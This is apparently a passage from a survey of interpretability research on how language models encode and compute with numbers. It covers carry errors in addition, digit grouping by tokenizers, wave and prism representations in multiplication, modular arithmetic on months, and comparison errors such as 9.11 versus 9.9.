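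$$Q\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies more than $z$ standard deviations above its mean.

Wen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit per token, with 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers. The error rate rose steeply when $\Phi$ was near a whole number and was lowest halfway between whole numbers. The formula fitted these error rates with $\sigma \approx 0.05$ and an $R^2$ of 0.80. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B showed the same pattern, with somewhat looser fits. In Qwen3-4B, $\sigma$ grew to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five, where errors are a risk at almost any value of $\Phi$.

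The noise account also fits the five carry situations better than random choice does. With $\sigma = 0.05$ and random digits, it predicts that the first digit is wrong in about 32% of sums like 246 + 155, 24% of sums like 256 + 142, and 2% or fewer of sums in the other three situations. On the first two kinds of sum, Mistral's error rates were 23% and 29%, and Gemma's were 19% and 14%. The value of $\sigma$ comes from a different model and longer sums, so the agreement is only rough.

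Two kinds of sum would distinguish the lookahead heuristic from the noise account more clearly. In 249 + 149 = 398, the tens sum to 8, so one column of lookahead rules out a carry, but $\Phi$ is 0.98 and the noise account predicts an error about a third of the time. In 240 + 150 = 390, the tens sum to 9, so the heuristic amounts to a guess, but $\Phi$ is 0.90 and the noise account predicts an error only about 2% of the time.

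### Strands within digit clusters

Wen and colleagues also plotted the last-layer vectors from which Qwen3-4B writes the fifth digit, using UMAP, a method that draws high-dimensional points in a plane while keeping close neighbours together. The vectors formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model was about to write. Each cluster split into strands according to the incoming carry of 0, 1 or 2. For example, the model can write a 3 because the column sums to 3 with no carry, to 2 with a carry of 1, or to 1 with a carry of 2, and these cases lay in different strands.

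Vectors with the same column sum formed a path through neighbouring clusters. For a column sum of 1, the path went from the cluster for 1 to the cluster for 2 and then 3 as the carry grew. The vectors for wrong answers lay mostly in the sparse zones between clusters, and 93% of the errors at this position were off by one.

Clusters by digit are unavoidable at the last layer, because a vector there has to point towards the digit the model will write. For the same reason, a vector that almost produced a different digit will lie between two clusters. The strands are more informative, since the output doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the digit. UMAP can create apparent structure, but Wen and colleagues found the same ordering by $\Phi$ when they measured distances in the full 2,560-dimensional space.

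One test of whether the position along a path matters was to push vectors from the average for "digit 4, carry 1" towards the average for "digit 5, carry 2". Two wrong answers near the boundary flipped to the correct digit after small pushes, while two typical correct answers needed larger pushes to change. This doesn't show that the carry itself has an effect, because at the last layer any push towards the cluster for 5 will raise the logit of 5.

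In a correction experiment, Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the column sum and another to read $\Phi$, and replaced the model's digit when it fitted neither the column sum nor any plausible carry. This raised digit accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6% and full-answer accuracy from 28.1% to 32.4%. In a stricter version of the method, supplying the true carry in place of the second probe's output raised digit accuracy to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%. Qwen3-4B therefore seems to add the digits within a column reliably and to lose accuracy mainly on the carry.

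The column sum and the carry both became readable at about layer 24 of 36. Readability rose most sharply in the output of the attention heads, and the MLP layers mostly followed. This may be why swapping the units group of MLP neurons did not pass on a carry in *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel and colleagues), although that paper studied a different model, Llama 3 8B.

### Grouping digits from the left or the right

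Three-digit tokens let a model write a number in fewer tokens, but the digit groups in different numbers may not line up by place value. In 2023, Singh and Strouse tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on adding numbers with seven to nine digits, after showing them eight worked examples. Writing the numbers with commas made both models split the digits into threes from the right instead of the left, so 8302080 became 8, 302 and 080. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% in GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% in GPT-4.

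The gain came from the grouping, not the commas. Other separators, such as a space or "#", worked about as well if they grouped the digits from the right. Separators that grouped from the left did not help, and neither did extra spaces, which give the model more tokens to process without changing the groups.

Their example 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 shows what the left grouping requires:

| | First group | Second group | Third group |
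|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 | 208 | 0 |
| Second number | 352 | 945 | 6 |
| Sum of the groups, with carries | 1183 | 153 | 6 |
| Answer as the model must write it | 118 | 315 | 36 |

The fourth digit of the answer, 3, is the last digit of the sum of the first groups, but the model has to write it in the same token as the first two digits of the sum of the second groups. When the answer was longer than both addends, as it is here, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of the sums right. In nearly all the sums it got wrong, it wrote the first three digits correctly and the fourth incorrectly.

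Singh and Strouse suspect that misalignment between input and output makes left grouping less accurate. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 did nearly as well with left grouping as with right grouping when the answer was the same length as one of the addends, even though the addends in most of those problems differed in length, which also misaligns the groups.

Accuracy did not depend clearly on the number of carries. This is compatible with the findings on lookahead, because a sum like 777 + 888 has a carry in every column but none that is hard to foresee. Almost all the remaining errors were off by one, and nearly all of these were in the last digit of a token, the digit that receives the carry from the next group.

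GPT-3.5 could also correct the grouping when worked examples showed it how to repeat the problem with commas before answering. It then did almost as well as when the original problem had commas. Writing only the answer with commas helped much less.

It is unclear how much of this still applies. The gap was small in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but grew again in the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo, the newest model they tested. They suggest that larger models are better at overcoming the effect of the grouping. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet add correctly as the numbers get longer. It scores only the final answers, so it cannot show whether these models have trouble with the same carries.

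### Reading a long number from its last token

The last token of a long number is the first position where a model could represent the whole value. Štefánik and colleagues tested how much of the number is present there. They put numbers of two to six tokens into BBC news texts published after the models' training data ended, and trained sinusoidal probes to read each earlier three-digit group from the vector at the last token.

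In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the probe read the second-to-last group with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth group back. So the vector holds up to three groups at once, each in the same kind of wave code as single-token numbers.

TunedLens, which learns to translate an internal vector into the model's final logits, gave a different result. It could recover number tokens from at most two steps back, and then with only 50% accuracy, though it found some trace of ordinary words up to five steps back. Štefánik and colleagues conclude that TunedLens underestimates what the vectors contain about numbers. The probe is also trained for a different task, which is to find a particular group rather than predict the model's output.

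These results concern how a model stores a number it has read, not how it adds. A model doesn't have to store a long number in one vector, because its attention heads can retrieve information from the earlier tokens.

### The order of the steps in Llama

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, followed sums through the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model solved 99.7% of sums with three-digit numbers, but 93% to 96% of those with four to six digits, whose answers take two tokens. Yan used the vector at the last token of "Calculate: $a$ + $b$ = " and looked for the layer at which probes could read each kind of information:

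| Stage | What Yan tested | When it became clear |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the problem | whether the larger number comes first, second, or both are equal | about layer 14 for four-digit numbers |
| Core calculation | carries in each column, and the sum itself | about layer 19 |
| Digits of the answer | hundreds, tens and units separately | after about layer 28 |
| Output | correct token ranks first under the logit lens | layers 23 to 31 |

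The first stage involves more than the form of the problem, since telling $a + b$ from $b + a$ requires comparing the two numbers. The gap between the second and third stages is doubtful, because Yan tested for the sum by having the probe choose among ten neighbouring sums, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in their last digit. A probe that can do this at layer 19 can already read the units digit at that layer. The probes for separate digits may have succeeded only at later layers partly because they had 1,000 problems to learn from, while the sum probes had 4,000.

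Yan describes the sequence as a structured calculation, somewhat like how people add. But a probe could read a carry from the model's representations of the sum and the two numbers, even if the model never computes the carry as a separate step. The study used only probes and the logit lens, which Yan notes cannot show what information the model uses. The carry tests used only three-digit numbers, so they do not cover carries between tokens.

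### Do the helices carry over?

The wave code extends to long numbers, at least in the small Llama model that Štefánik and colleagues probed, where each group of digits has its own waves. The small networks that Fu and colleagues trained on long sums also developed waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. There is less evidence that models add long numbers by rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix on sums of numbers below 100, where each number and each answer was a single token.

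When a number spans several tokens, a carry into one token would have to turn every circle for that token by one extra step. One could test this in Llama by comparing 111,382 + 111,634 with 111,382 + 111,534. The first token of the answer changes from 223 to 222 only because the carry disappears, so the helix at that position should turn back by one step. None of the experiments described here measured this.

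The evidence conflicts on whether models with one-digit tokens arrange digits in a circle. Wen and colleagues report that in Qwen3 the clusters for 0 and 9 lie far apart, though they would be neighbors on a circle. An earlier study of Gemma found digit clusters arranged in a circle in its deeper layers. Wen and colleagues worked mainly at the last layer, where the vectors have to match the output directions of the ten digits, so a circle might exist earlier and disappear by then. They expect models with multi-digit tokens to have a similar geometry, with the carry mixed more closely into the rest of the number, but they did not test any.

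## Do the same encodings serve multiplication and other operations?

Subtraction suits a code built on circles because it rotates them backwards. For 85 − 48, the angle on the period-10 circle is 180 − 288 = −108 degrees. This is the same as 252 degrees, the position of 7, which is the last digit of the answer, 37. Gemma4-12B-it seems to use nearly the same directions for addition and subtraction, since Juan and colleagues improved transfer between the two by only 5.5 percentage points when they fitted a rotation and a change of scale.

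Multiplication does not fit rotation in this way. In GPT-J, replacing the real vector with the helix worked less well for multiplying by 1.5 than for adding or subtracting.

### Why rotation does not multiply

On the period-10 circle, adding the angles of 7 and 8 gives the angle of 5, the last digit of 7 + 8. The product 56 ends in 6, which lies at 216 degrees. To reach 6 by rotation, a model would have to turn by the angle of 8 seven times (7 × 288 = 2,016 degrees, or five full turns and 216 degrees). One of the numbers has to be used as a count of turns, which its angle doesn't supply.

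The last digit of $7b$ follows a wave in $b$ of period 10/7, which at whole numbers looks like a wave of period 3.33 running backwards. Multiplying by 1 or 9 gives a wave of period 10, by 2 or 8 period 5, by 4 or 6 period 2.5, and by 5 period 2. A model could therefore find the last digit of a product by using one number to choose which of the other number's circles to read, whereas addition uses the same circles whatever the numbers are.

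A magnitude direction with logarithmic spacing would help a model estimate the size of a product, because adding logarithms multiplies the numbers. The base-10 logarithms of 37 and 48 are about 1.568 and 1.681, and their sum, 3.249, is approximately the logarithm of the product, 1,776. But a small error in the logarithm changes the later digits of the product, so this method gives only a rough size.

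For multiplication modulo a prime, a different kind of logarithm makes rotation exact. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a one-layer transformer on products modulo 113. Because 113 is prime, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and the exponent is its discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. For example, 9 is $3^2$ and 27 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$ = 243, which is 17 modulo 113. When Nguyen sorted the numbers by exponent, the embeddings showed four strong waves, and 496 of the 512 MLP neurons each followed mainly one wave. In numerical order, the spectrum looked flat. About 80% of training runs with this modulus produced the same solution.

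This result doesn't transfer directly to pretrained models, because not every digit in base 10 has such an exponent. The digits 1, 3, 7 and 9 are the last digits of powers of 3, but 2 × 5 and 4 × 5 both end in 0, so multiplying by 5 loses information, which a rotation can't do. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied the same difficulty in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, using products modulo 165 (3 × 5 × 11). Their small network seems to group numbers by the factors they share with 165 and to use separate waves within each group, though the evidence is only correlational. Ordinary text is also unlikely to teach a pretrained model to order numbers by exponent, with 17 between 81 and 51.

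### How many digits each digit depends on

In long multiplication, each column adds up several products of digits. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the units, with missing digits counted as 0. If $r_{k-1}$ is the carry into column $k$, then

$$t_k = r_{k-1} + \sum_{i=0}^{k} a_i b_{k-i}, \qquad c_k = t_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \frac{t_k - c_k}{10}$$

Here $t_k$ is the column's total and $c_k$ the digit of the answer. For 1234 × 5678 = 7,006,652, the columns are:

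| Place | Products in the column | Their sum | Carry in | Digit | Digit pairs it depends on, including through carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 4×8 | 32 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens | 4×7, 3×8 | 52 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 4×6, 3×7, 2×8 | 61 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Thousands | 4×5, 3×6, 2×7, 1×8 | 60 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Ten-thousands | 3×5, 2×6, 1×7 | 34 | 6 | 0 | 13 |
| Hundred-thousands | 2×5, 1×6 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
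| Millions | 1×5 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 16 |

Multiplication also produces larger carries than addition. Adding two numbers never carries more than 1, while 9999 × 9999 carries 35 out of the thousands column. The first digit of the answer technically depends on every pair of digits, but the approximate size of the two numbers usually determines it. The middle digits are the hardest because neither the approximate size of the numbers nor their last digits determine them.

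### Training with steps that disappear

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers from random weights to multiply two four-digit numbers, with the units digit written first. Each network had two layers with four attention heads and learned from 80,800 problems. In what they call standard fine-tuning, the training examples contained only problems and answers. In implicit chain-of-thought training, the examples at first also contained the partial products and running sums. For 12 × 34, the partial products are 48 and 360, and the running sum is 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the start of these steps, until only the problem and the answer remained.

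The network trained with disappearing steps reached 100% accuracy on new problems. The other got about 1% of answers right, although on average about 81% of the eight digits in each answer were correct. It learned the units, the tens and the leading digit first, then the hundreds, and never learned the four digits between the hundreds and the leading digit. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better. Bai and colleagues conclude that scaling does not help, but they also cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95%, so larger models can do much better.

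Bai and colleagues examined the successful network's attention to see how it works. In the first layer, each head attends to one digit from each number and stores the result at an earlier position in the text. The second layer's heads then collect the stored pairs needed for the next digit. They describe these heads as implementing the partial products, but a head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted sum of their vectors. This sum can identify the pair, such as 7 and 8, but a nonlinear step, presumably in an MLP layer, still has to turn it into 56.

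A linear probe could read the column total $t_k$ much more accurately from the successful network than from the failing one. The researchers then trained a third network on problems and answers alone, with an extra penalty whenever its second-layer heads did not predict this total. It reached 99% accuracy. A network of this size can therefore learn the task without written steps, but the usual training does not teach it to. This method works only when researchers already know which intermediate quantity the network needs.

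### The pentagonal prism

The successful network's last layer arranges the ten digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism, while the failing network's vectors show no obvious pattern. Bai and colleagues saw the prism in the three strongest principal components, and it follows from waves of period 5 and 2. Place digit $n$ at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{5},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{5},\ h(-1)^n\right)$$

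The first two coordinates put digits five apart at the same position, and the third separates them by lifting even digits and lowering odd ones, so each digit gets its own corner:

| Angle on the period-5 circle | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even pentagon | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Odd pentagon | 5 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 9 |

This arrangement splits the task of finding a product's last digit into two easier problems. For example, 7 × 8 is even because 8 is even. Dividing 7 and 8 by 5 leaves remainders of 2 and 3, and their product, 6, leaves a remainder of 1. The only even digit that leaves a remainder of 1 is 6, so the product ends in 6. Bai and colleagues did not test whether the network multiplies this way.

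Digits that are close in value are not always close together on the prism. If the circle has radius 1 and the even and odd faces are $2h$ apart, the squared distance is 1.38 between digits that differ by 4 or 6, and $1.38 + 4h^2$ between digits that differ by 1. Parity was the strongest principal component, so $4h^2$ must be at least 2 if the ten digits are about equally common. The nearest neighbours of 3 are then 7 and 9, and a small error in reading the prism should give a wrong digit of the right parity.

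The prism may not be the complete shape. Bai and colleagues fitted a constant and waves of period 10, 5 and 2 to the network's digit representations and got a median $R^2$ of 0.84 for the embeddings and 0.99 for the last layer. The same fit to ten random values would give about 0.56 on average. Adding waves of period 3.33 and 2.5 made the fit perfect, but ten independent terms can match any ten values.

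### A carry on a ring

Training can also succeed without written steps or an extra penalty. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a network with 4.8 million parameters on the same kind of problem, with the leading digit first. With a space between all digits, it got 89% of answers right in the best of three runs and 78% in the worst. Without spaces, it got 1% in a single run. They suggest that a space gives the network a position where it can work out the next digit without also representing the previous one, but they have not yet ruled out other reasons, such as the extra positions for computation.

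At the space before each digit of the answer, the network's vectors form a ring, ordered by the carry into that column (0 to 30 in their data). To test whether the network uses the ring, the researchers paired problems that had different carries into the thousands column but the same or nearly the same sum of products there. They then copied the vector at the space before the thousands digit from one problem into the other. Copying it after the fifth of six layers changed the digit to the one implied by the other problem's carry in 84% of cases. Because the sums were so close, the vector could hold the column's total (the carry plus the sum of products) instead of the carry alone.

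The network's remaining errors were almost always off by one. A carry that is wrong by 1 would cause this. The network's embeddings place the digits on a circle in order of value, so a small error in position on that circle would also cause it.

### Which digits go wrong in pretrained models?

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small pretrained models on 16,991 products, ranging from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit. They checked how often a wrong tens digit had the same parity as the right one. If wrong digits were chosen at random, this would happen in four of nine cases, or 44.4%.

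| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

In Qwen3.5-2B, the pattern disappeared in the highest places, where 64% of wrong ten-thousands digits and 85% of wrong hundred-thousands digits were off by one and so had the wrong parity. Wrong answers missed the true product by only 1.1% on average, so they were about the right size.

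The noisy-carry account that fitted Qwen3-4B's addition errors does not explain Qwen3.5-2B's errors in multiplying two-digit numbers. When Bolton and colleagues fitted its formula to these products, it did worse than a flat line ($R^2$ = −1.74). Carries still matter, since the model was more accurate on products without them. But carries can be as large as 17 in these products, and errors did not cluster where the carry was close to changing.

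The tens-digit errors are also evidence against a single noisy number line or a circle with the digits in order, because both would mostly produce neighbouring digits, which have the wrong parity. The errors fit a code with several periods in which period 2 is the most reliable, as in the prism. Measuring how far the wrong digits are from the correct ones would test this further. If Qwen decodes its digits from a prism, errors of 4 and 6 should outnumber errors of 2 and 8.

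The parity wave probably runs over the digit that the model is about to write. A single wave of period 2 over that digit would explain the parity pattern in both the tens and hundreds digits, whereas waves over the whole product would need periods of 20 and 200. When Qwen3.5-2B multiplied three-digit numbers and got the hundreds digit wrong, the digit still had the right parity 91% of the time. However, Bolton and colleagues did not look inside any model, and the effect was absent in Llama and Gemma, which they think may be too inaccurate for a pattern to show.

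### Adding months in base 10

*Arithmetic in the Wild* gives several kinds of evidence that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" through the ordinary sum, 8 + 6 = 14, even though it represents the months on a circle at the token where it reads them. Rotation on this circle would give the answer without the sum, since August lies at 240 degrees and adding half a turn for six months leads to 60 degrees, which is February. If the model worked this way, "four months after November" would be as easy as "four months after January".

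Llama's accuracy already suggests this, since it falls when the sum runs past the end of the cycle. Setting the 28 addition neurons in layer 18 to zero also hurts all three kinds of question:

| Questions | Right, sum within the cycle | Right, sum past the end | Right, adding up to one cycle | The same, with 28 neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% | 81.3% | 36.8% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% | 91.8% | 40.8% |
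| Hours | 100% | 60.6% | 93.1% | 50.7% |

The researchers also copied internal vectors between ordinary sums and questions about cycles, but only along the directions that carry the answer. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should make Llama answer February. At layer 18, copying gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for each kind of question, and for months about as often as the unmodified Llama answers correctly. Copying from month questions into sums never made Llama answer with a month. Questions whose answer is September led to 9 or 21, depending on the sum. A circle of 12 months could not produce this difference, because 9 and 21 have the same position on it.

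These copies also help explain Llama's mistakes. For month questions that Llama answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", the copied vector still produced the right sum (here 30) in 63% of cases. In these cases the addition had worked but the conversion to a month had failed.

To test the waves themselves, the researchers trained probes for periods such as 2, 5 and 10 on ordinary addition only, then used them to change the sum in questions about cycles. For example, setting the waves to 6 in "four months after March" should change the answer from July to June. On average, this moved the probability to the intended answer, but it largely failed for some questions, such as "three months after January".

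The evidence is least clear for weekdays. Copying from weekday questions into sums gave results that were four too high, as if Monday were 5. Changing the waves, however, worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. The researchers have no good explanation for this. They tested only questions that count forwards, not ones like "four months before July", and did not trace how Llama converts 14 to February.

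## Why do models misjudge which of two numbers is larger?

Comparing two numbers looks easier than adding them, because a model with a magnitude direction only has to find which number lies further along it. Small open models answer most comparisons correctly, and *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* reports 100% accuracy when both numbers have the same notation. Models make mistakes much more often when the two numbers have different notations or units, and a decimal point can also cause errors.

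In two early studies from 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced the circuit, or connected set of components, that GPT-2 uses to favour years greater than a given one, and Shah, Marupudi and colleagues examined how models represent numbers. Cacioli reports that the second study found effects also seen in people, who find two numbers harder to compare when they are close together or both large.

### Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?

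*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* tests whether models can tell which of two numbers is larger when one is in ordinary notation and the other is in scientific notation. The researchers tested seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 11,200 of these questions, using numbers with two to nine digits before the decimal point.

The researchers first fitted linear probes for $\log_2 n$ at the last token of each number. In Mistral-7B, the best probe for ordinary decimals and scientific notation together explained more than 99.8% of the variation, with a median error of 2.3%. On numbers from scientific papers it explained 51%, with a median error of 19%. The researchers attribute the low error to the fixed wording of their questions, and suspect that numbers in papers play too many roles for one direction to cover. The two notations only partly share a direction. A probe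 fitted to ordinary decimals explained 56% of the variation among numbers in scientific notation, and the reverse probe explained 34%.

These probes cannot order two numbers that differ by less than about 15%. The researchers therefore trained a linear classifier on the vector at the end of the question to predict which number is larger. They compared it with the models' own answers, which they collected after showing each model one worked example:

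| Model | Own answers | Classifier | Own answers after ordinary fine-tuning | Own answers after fine-tuning with the classifier's objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.2% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.1% | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
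| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the small models barely use information that a linear classifier can read from their vectors. The researchers could not probe GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, because its internals are not public.

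Part of the gap comes from the method. The classifier learned from 8,000 questions, while the models saw a single example. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, the position of the correct answer in that example. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in the example, Llama-2 switched to the first. Its 50.8% score therefore reflects copying a position and is little evidence of how well it can compare numbers. All the models improved with up to five examples, but the small ones stayed near chance when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other. The two GPT-4.1 models got 75% to 85% of these close pairs right.

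An accurate classifier also doesn't prove that the model has made the comparison. If the last vector contains the logarithms of both numbers, a linear classifier can subtract one from the other itself. The researchers tested for this by training another probe to predict $\log_2(a/b)$. In four of the seven models, the classifier did much better than this probe on pairs of close numbers, which suggests those models compare the numbers internally.

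Ordinary fine-tuning on the 8,000 questions raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%. When the researchers also rewarded the model for making the classifier succeed at a layer 90% of the way through the network, the average rose to 94.8%. (The abstract describes this 3.2-point gain as an improvement over the base models, but the results show that it is over ordinary fine-tuning.) The effect ranged from a loss of 0.6 points in Llama-3.1 to a gain of 11.1 points in one DeepSeek model.

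The researchers conclude that better internal knowledge causes better answers. However, the classifier's objective is the same comparison the model has to make, so the extra training may just be more practice. An objective that rewarded accurate magnitudes brought no improvement, perhaps because the magnitudes were already accurate on these questions.

### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

With units, the larger numeral can belong to the smaller quantity. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied such pairs in Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numerals and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the sizes of the units, the first quantity is larger when this margin is positive:

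$$(\log_{10} r_1 - \log_{10} r_2) + (\log_{10} s_1 - \log_{10} s_2)$$

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numerals contribute 1.96 and the units −2, so the margin is −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly larger. Accuracy was high when the margin was far from zero and fell sharply when it was close to zero.

Any imprecise comparison would produce that pattern. To find out what the models rely on, Sasaki and colleagues measured how strongly each model preferred one answer over the other and fitted linear models to predict this preference. The table shows how much of the variation they explained for Qwen3-4B on metric lengths:

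| Input to the linear model | All pairs | Pairs with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The margin | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 69.2% | 3.5% |
| Which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |

In the right-hand column the two quantities differ by a factor of at most 1.6. The margin between them explains almost none of the variation in Qwen's preference, though it would explain about 75% if Qwen always preferred the larger quantity by the same amount and the margins were evenly spread. Two crude cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, explain most of the variation. For 110 cm and 1.2 m these cues conflict, and Qwen's preference depends on how it weighs them. Sasaki and colleagues compare this to the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described for arithmetic.

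They also changed the models' internal vectors. They trained one subspace to hold the difference between the numerals and another to hold the difference between the units, then replaced the contents of each with the contents from other questions. The models' answers followed the new differences more often than when they trained the subspaces to hold the two quantities on a common scale. The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit.

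This supports the view that Qwen compares numeral with numeral and unit with unit instead of first converting both quantities to metres. The comparison could still be exact, because adding the two exact differences gives the exact margin. The evidence for crude cues comes from the linear models. The subspaces together took up 1,024 of Qwen3-4B's 2,560 dimensions, so each swap could have carried over a lot besides the intended differences.

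### Numbers that look alike

The similarity of two numbers' digits as text can also interfere with judgments of size. The similarity ratings that Marjieh and colleagues collected reflect both the logarithmic distance between the numbers and the edit distance between their digit strings. The balance between the two changed when the prompt marked the numbers as integers, as in int(785), or as strings, as in str(785).

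Edit distance also had more influence when the base was unfamiliar. When the prompt presented the numbers in base 4, the share explained by logarithmic distance in Llama-3.1-70B fell from 78% to 34%, and the share explained by edit distance rose from 11% to 37%. The models apparently rely more on comparing characters when they are less able to work out a numeral's value.

Marjieh and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B for logarithmic distance and edit distance at the last token before the model's rating. Predictions from the probe trained on logarithmic distance correlated at 0.92 with that distance and at 0.39 with edit distance. The edit-distance probe was less selective, with correlations of 0.65 for edit distance and 0.53 for logarithmic distance. Some overlap is unavoidable, since numbers close in value often share digits.

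To see whether this affects decisions, they asked models to choose between test tubes with concentrations of 685 and 791 parts per million for a task that needed about 785. The 791 tube is closer in value, but 685 differs from 785 in only one digit. Llama-3.1-8B chose the number with more matching digits in 36.9% of such cases, Llama-3.1-70B in 11.4% and GPT-4o in 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the rates rose to 47.0%, 19.0% and 0.4%.

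The 47.0% is hard to interpret because a model choosing at random between the two options would pick the lookalike half the time. The shared digits may have influenced Llama-3.1-8B's choices, or the model may just have failed to compare the longer numbers. A separate code for each digit could also contribute, because it places 685 close to 785.

### Why would 9.11 seem larger than 9.9?

The best-known mistake of this kind is the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, blames the tokenizer, which often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". A model that compares the last tokens finds 11 larger than 9. To get the right answer, it has to divide each token by a power of ten that depends on the token's length:

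$$\frac{11}{10^2} = 0.11 \qquad \frac{9}{10^1} = 0.9$$

If this explanation is right, models that read one digit at a time should rarely make the mistake, because the first digits after the point, 1 and 9, show which number is larger. The experiments with units included both kinds of tokenizer and found similar patterns, but they can't test this explanation because every number had exactly three digits after the point. Comparing those digits as whole numbers, such as 110 and 900, gives the right order.

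Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, provides evidence against tokenization as the whole cause. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct always called 9.11 larger than 9.8 when the question came in a format with "Q:" and "A:", and always answered correctly in a plainer format that ended in "Answer:". The digits were the same in both. The table compares Llama's answers in the question-and-answer format with what we should expect if it compared the digits after the point as whole numbers:

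| Pair | Digits after the point | Expected from comparing them as whole numbers | Llama's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 8 and 11 | wrong | wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | 7 and 12 | wrong | right |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | 85 and 9 | wrong | right |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | 4 and 25 | wrong | right |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | 9 and 11 | wrong | wrong |

Llama's tokenizer has a token for every whole number up to 999, so "10" is a single token just as "9" is, and all five pairs are split the same way. This counts against Sandoval's suggestion that 10.9 and 10.11 behave differently because of how the tokenizer handles two-digit numbers.

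Another explanation is that the model reads the numbers as dates, Bible verses or software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. This could explain why the errors depend on the pair, because some strings are much more familiar in these roles than others. "9.11" resembles the usual name for the attacks of 11 September 2001, and 10.9 and 10.11 are both versions of Apple's desktop operating system. A general habit of reading decimals as dates or versions would not explain this dependence, since it should also put 8.12 after 8.7. The prompt could also influence the reading, much as int() and str() shifted the similarity ratings.

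Five pairs from one model are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Asking about 9.11 and 9.9 metres would be a better test, because the unit rules out reading the numbers as dates or versions but leaves their tokens unchanged. The test would need several phrasings because the format matters so much.

Sandoval also repaired the error by copying attention patterns at layer 10 from the plain format into the question-and-answer format, and caused it by copying them in the opposite direction. Sandoval reports that any eight even-numbered heads were enough for the repair and that odd-numbered heads never worked. This is surprising because the network's design does not treat even-numbered and odd-numbered heads differently. The repair failed for 10.9 and 10.11, the only other pair with an error. The 1,000 repetitions behind the main result add little evidence, since the model was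 set to give its most probable answer each time.

### Do current models still make this mistake?

The evidence above does not settle why models make this mistake. Ni writes that state-of-the-art models frequently make errors such as 9.11 > 9.9, but reports test results only for broader groups of tasks. These tests covered GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, all of which now have successors. When comparing decimals, Claude maintained at least 90% accuracy on much longer numbers than the other two.

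Letting a model reason at length before it answers seems to help less with comparison than with calculation. With numbers beyond the usual length, raising Gemini 3's reasoning setting from minimal to high increased its accuracy by about 9 percentage points on a group of tasks that includes comparison, rounding and conversion between formats, and by about 29 points on arithmetic and operations on digits. Across all these tasks, the high setting used about 21 times as many tokens per question.

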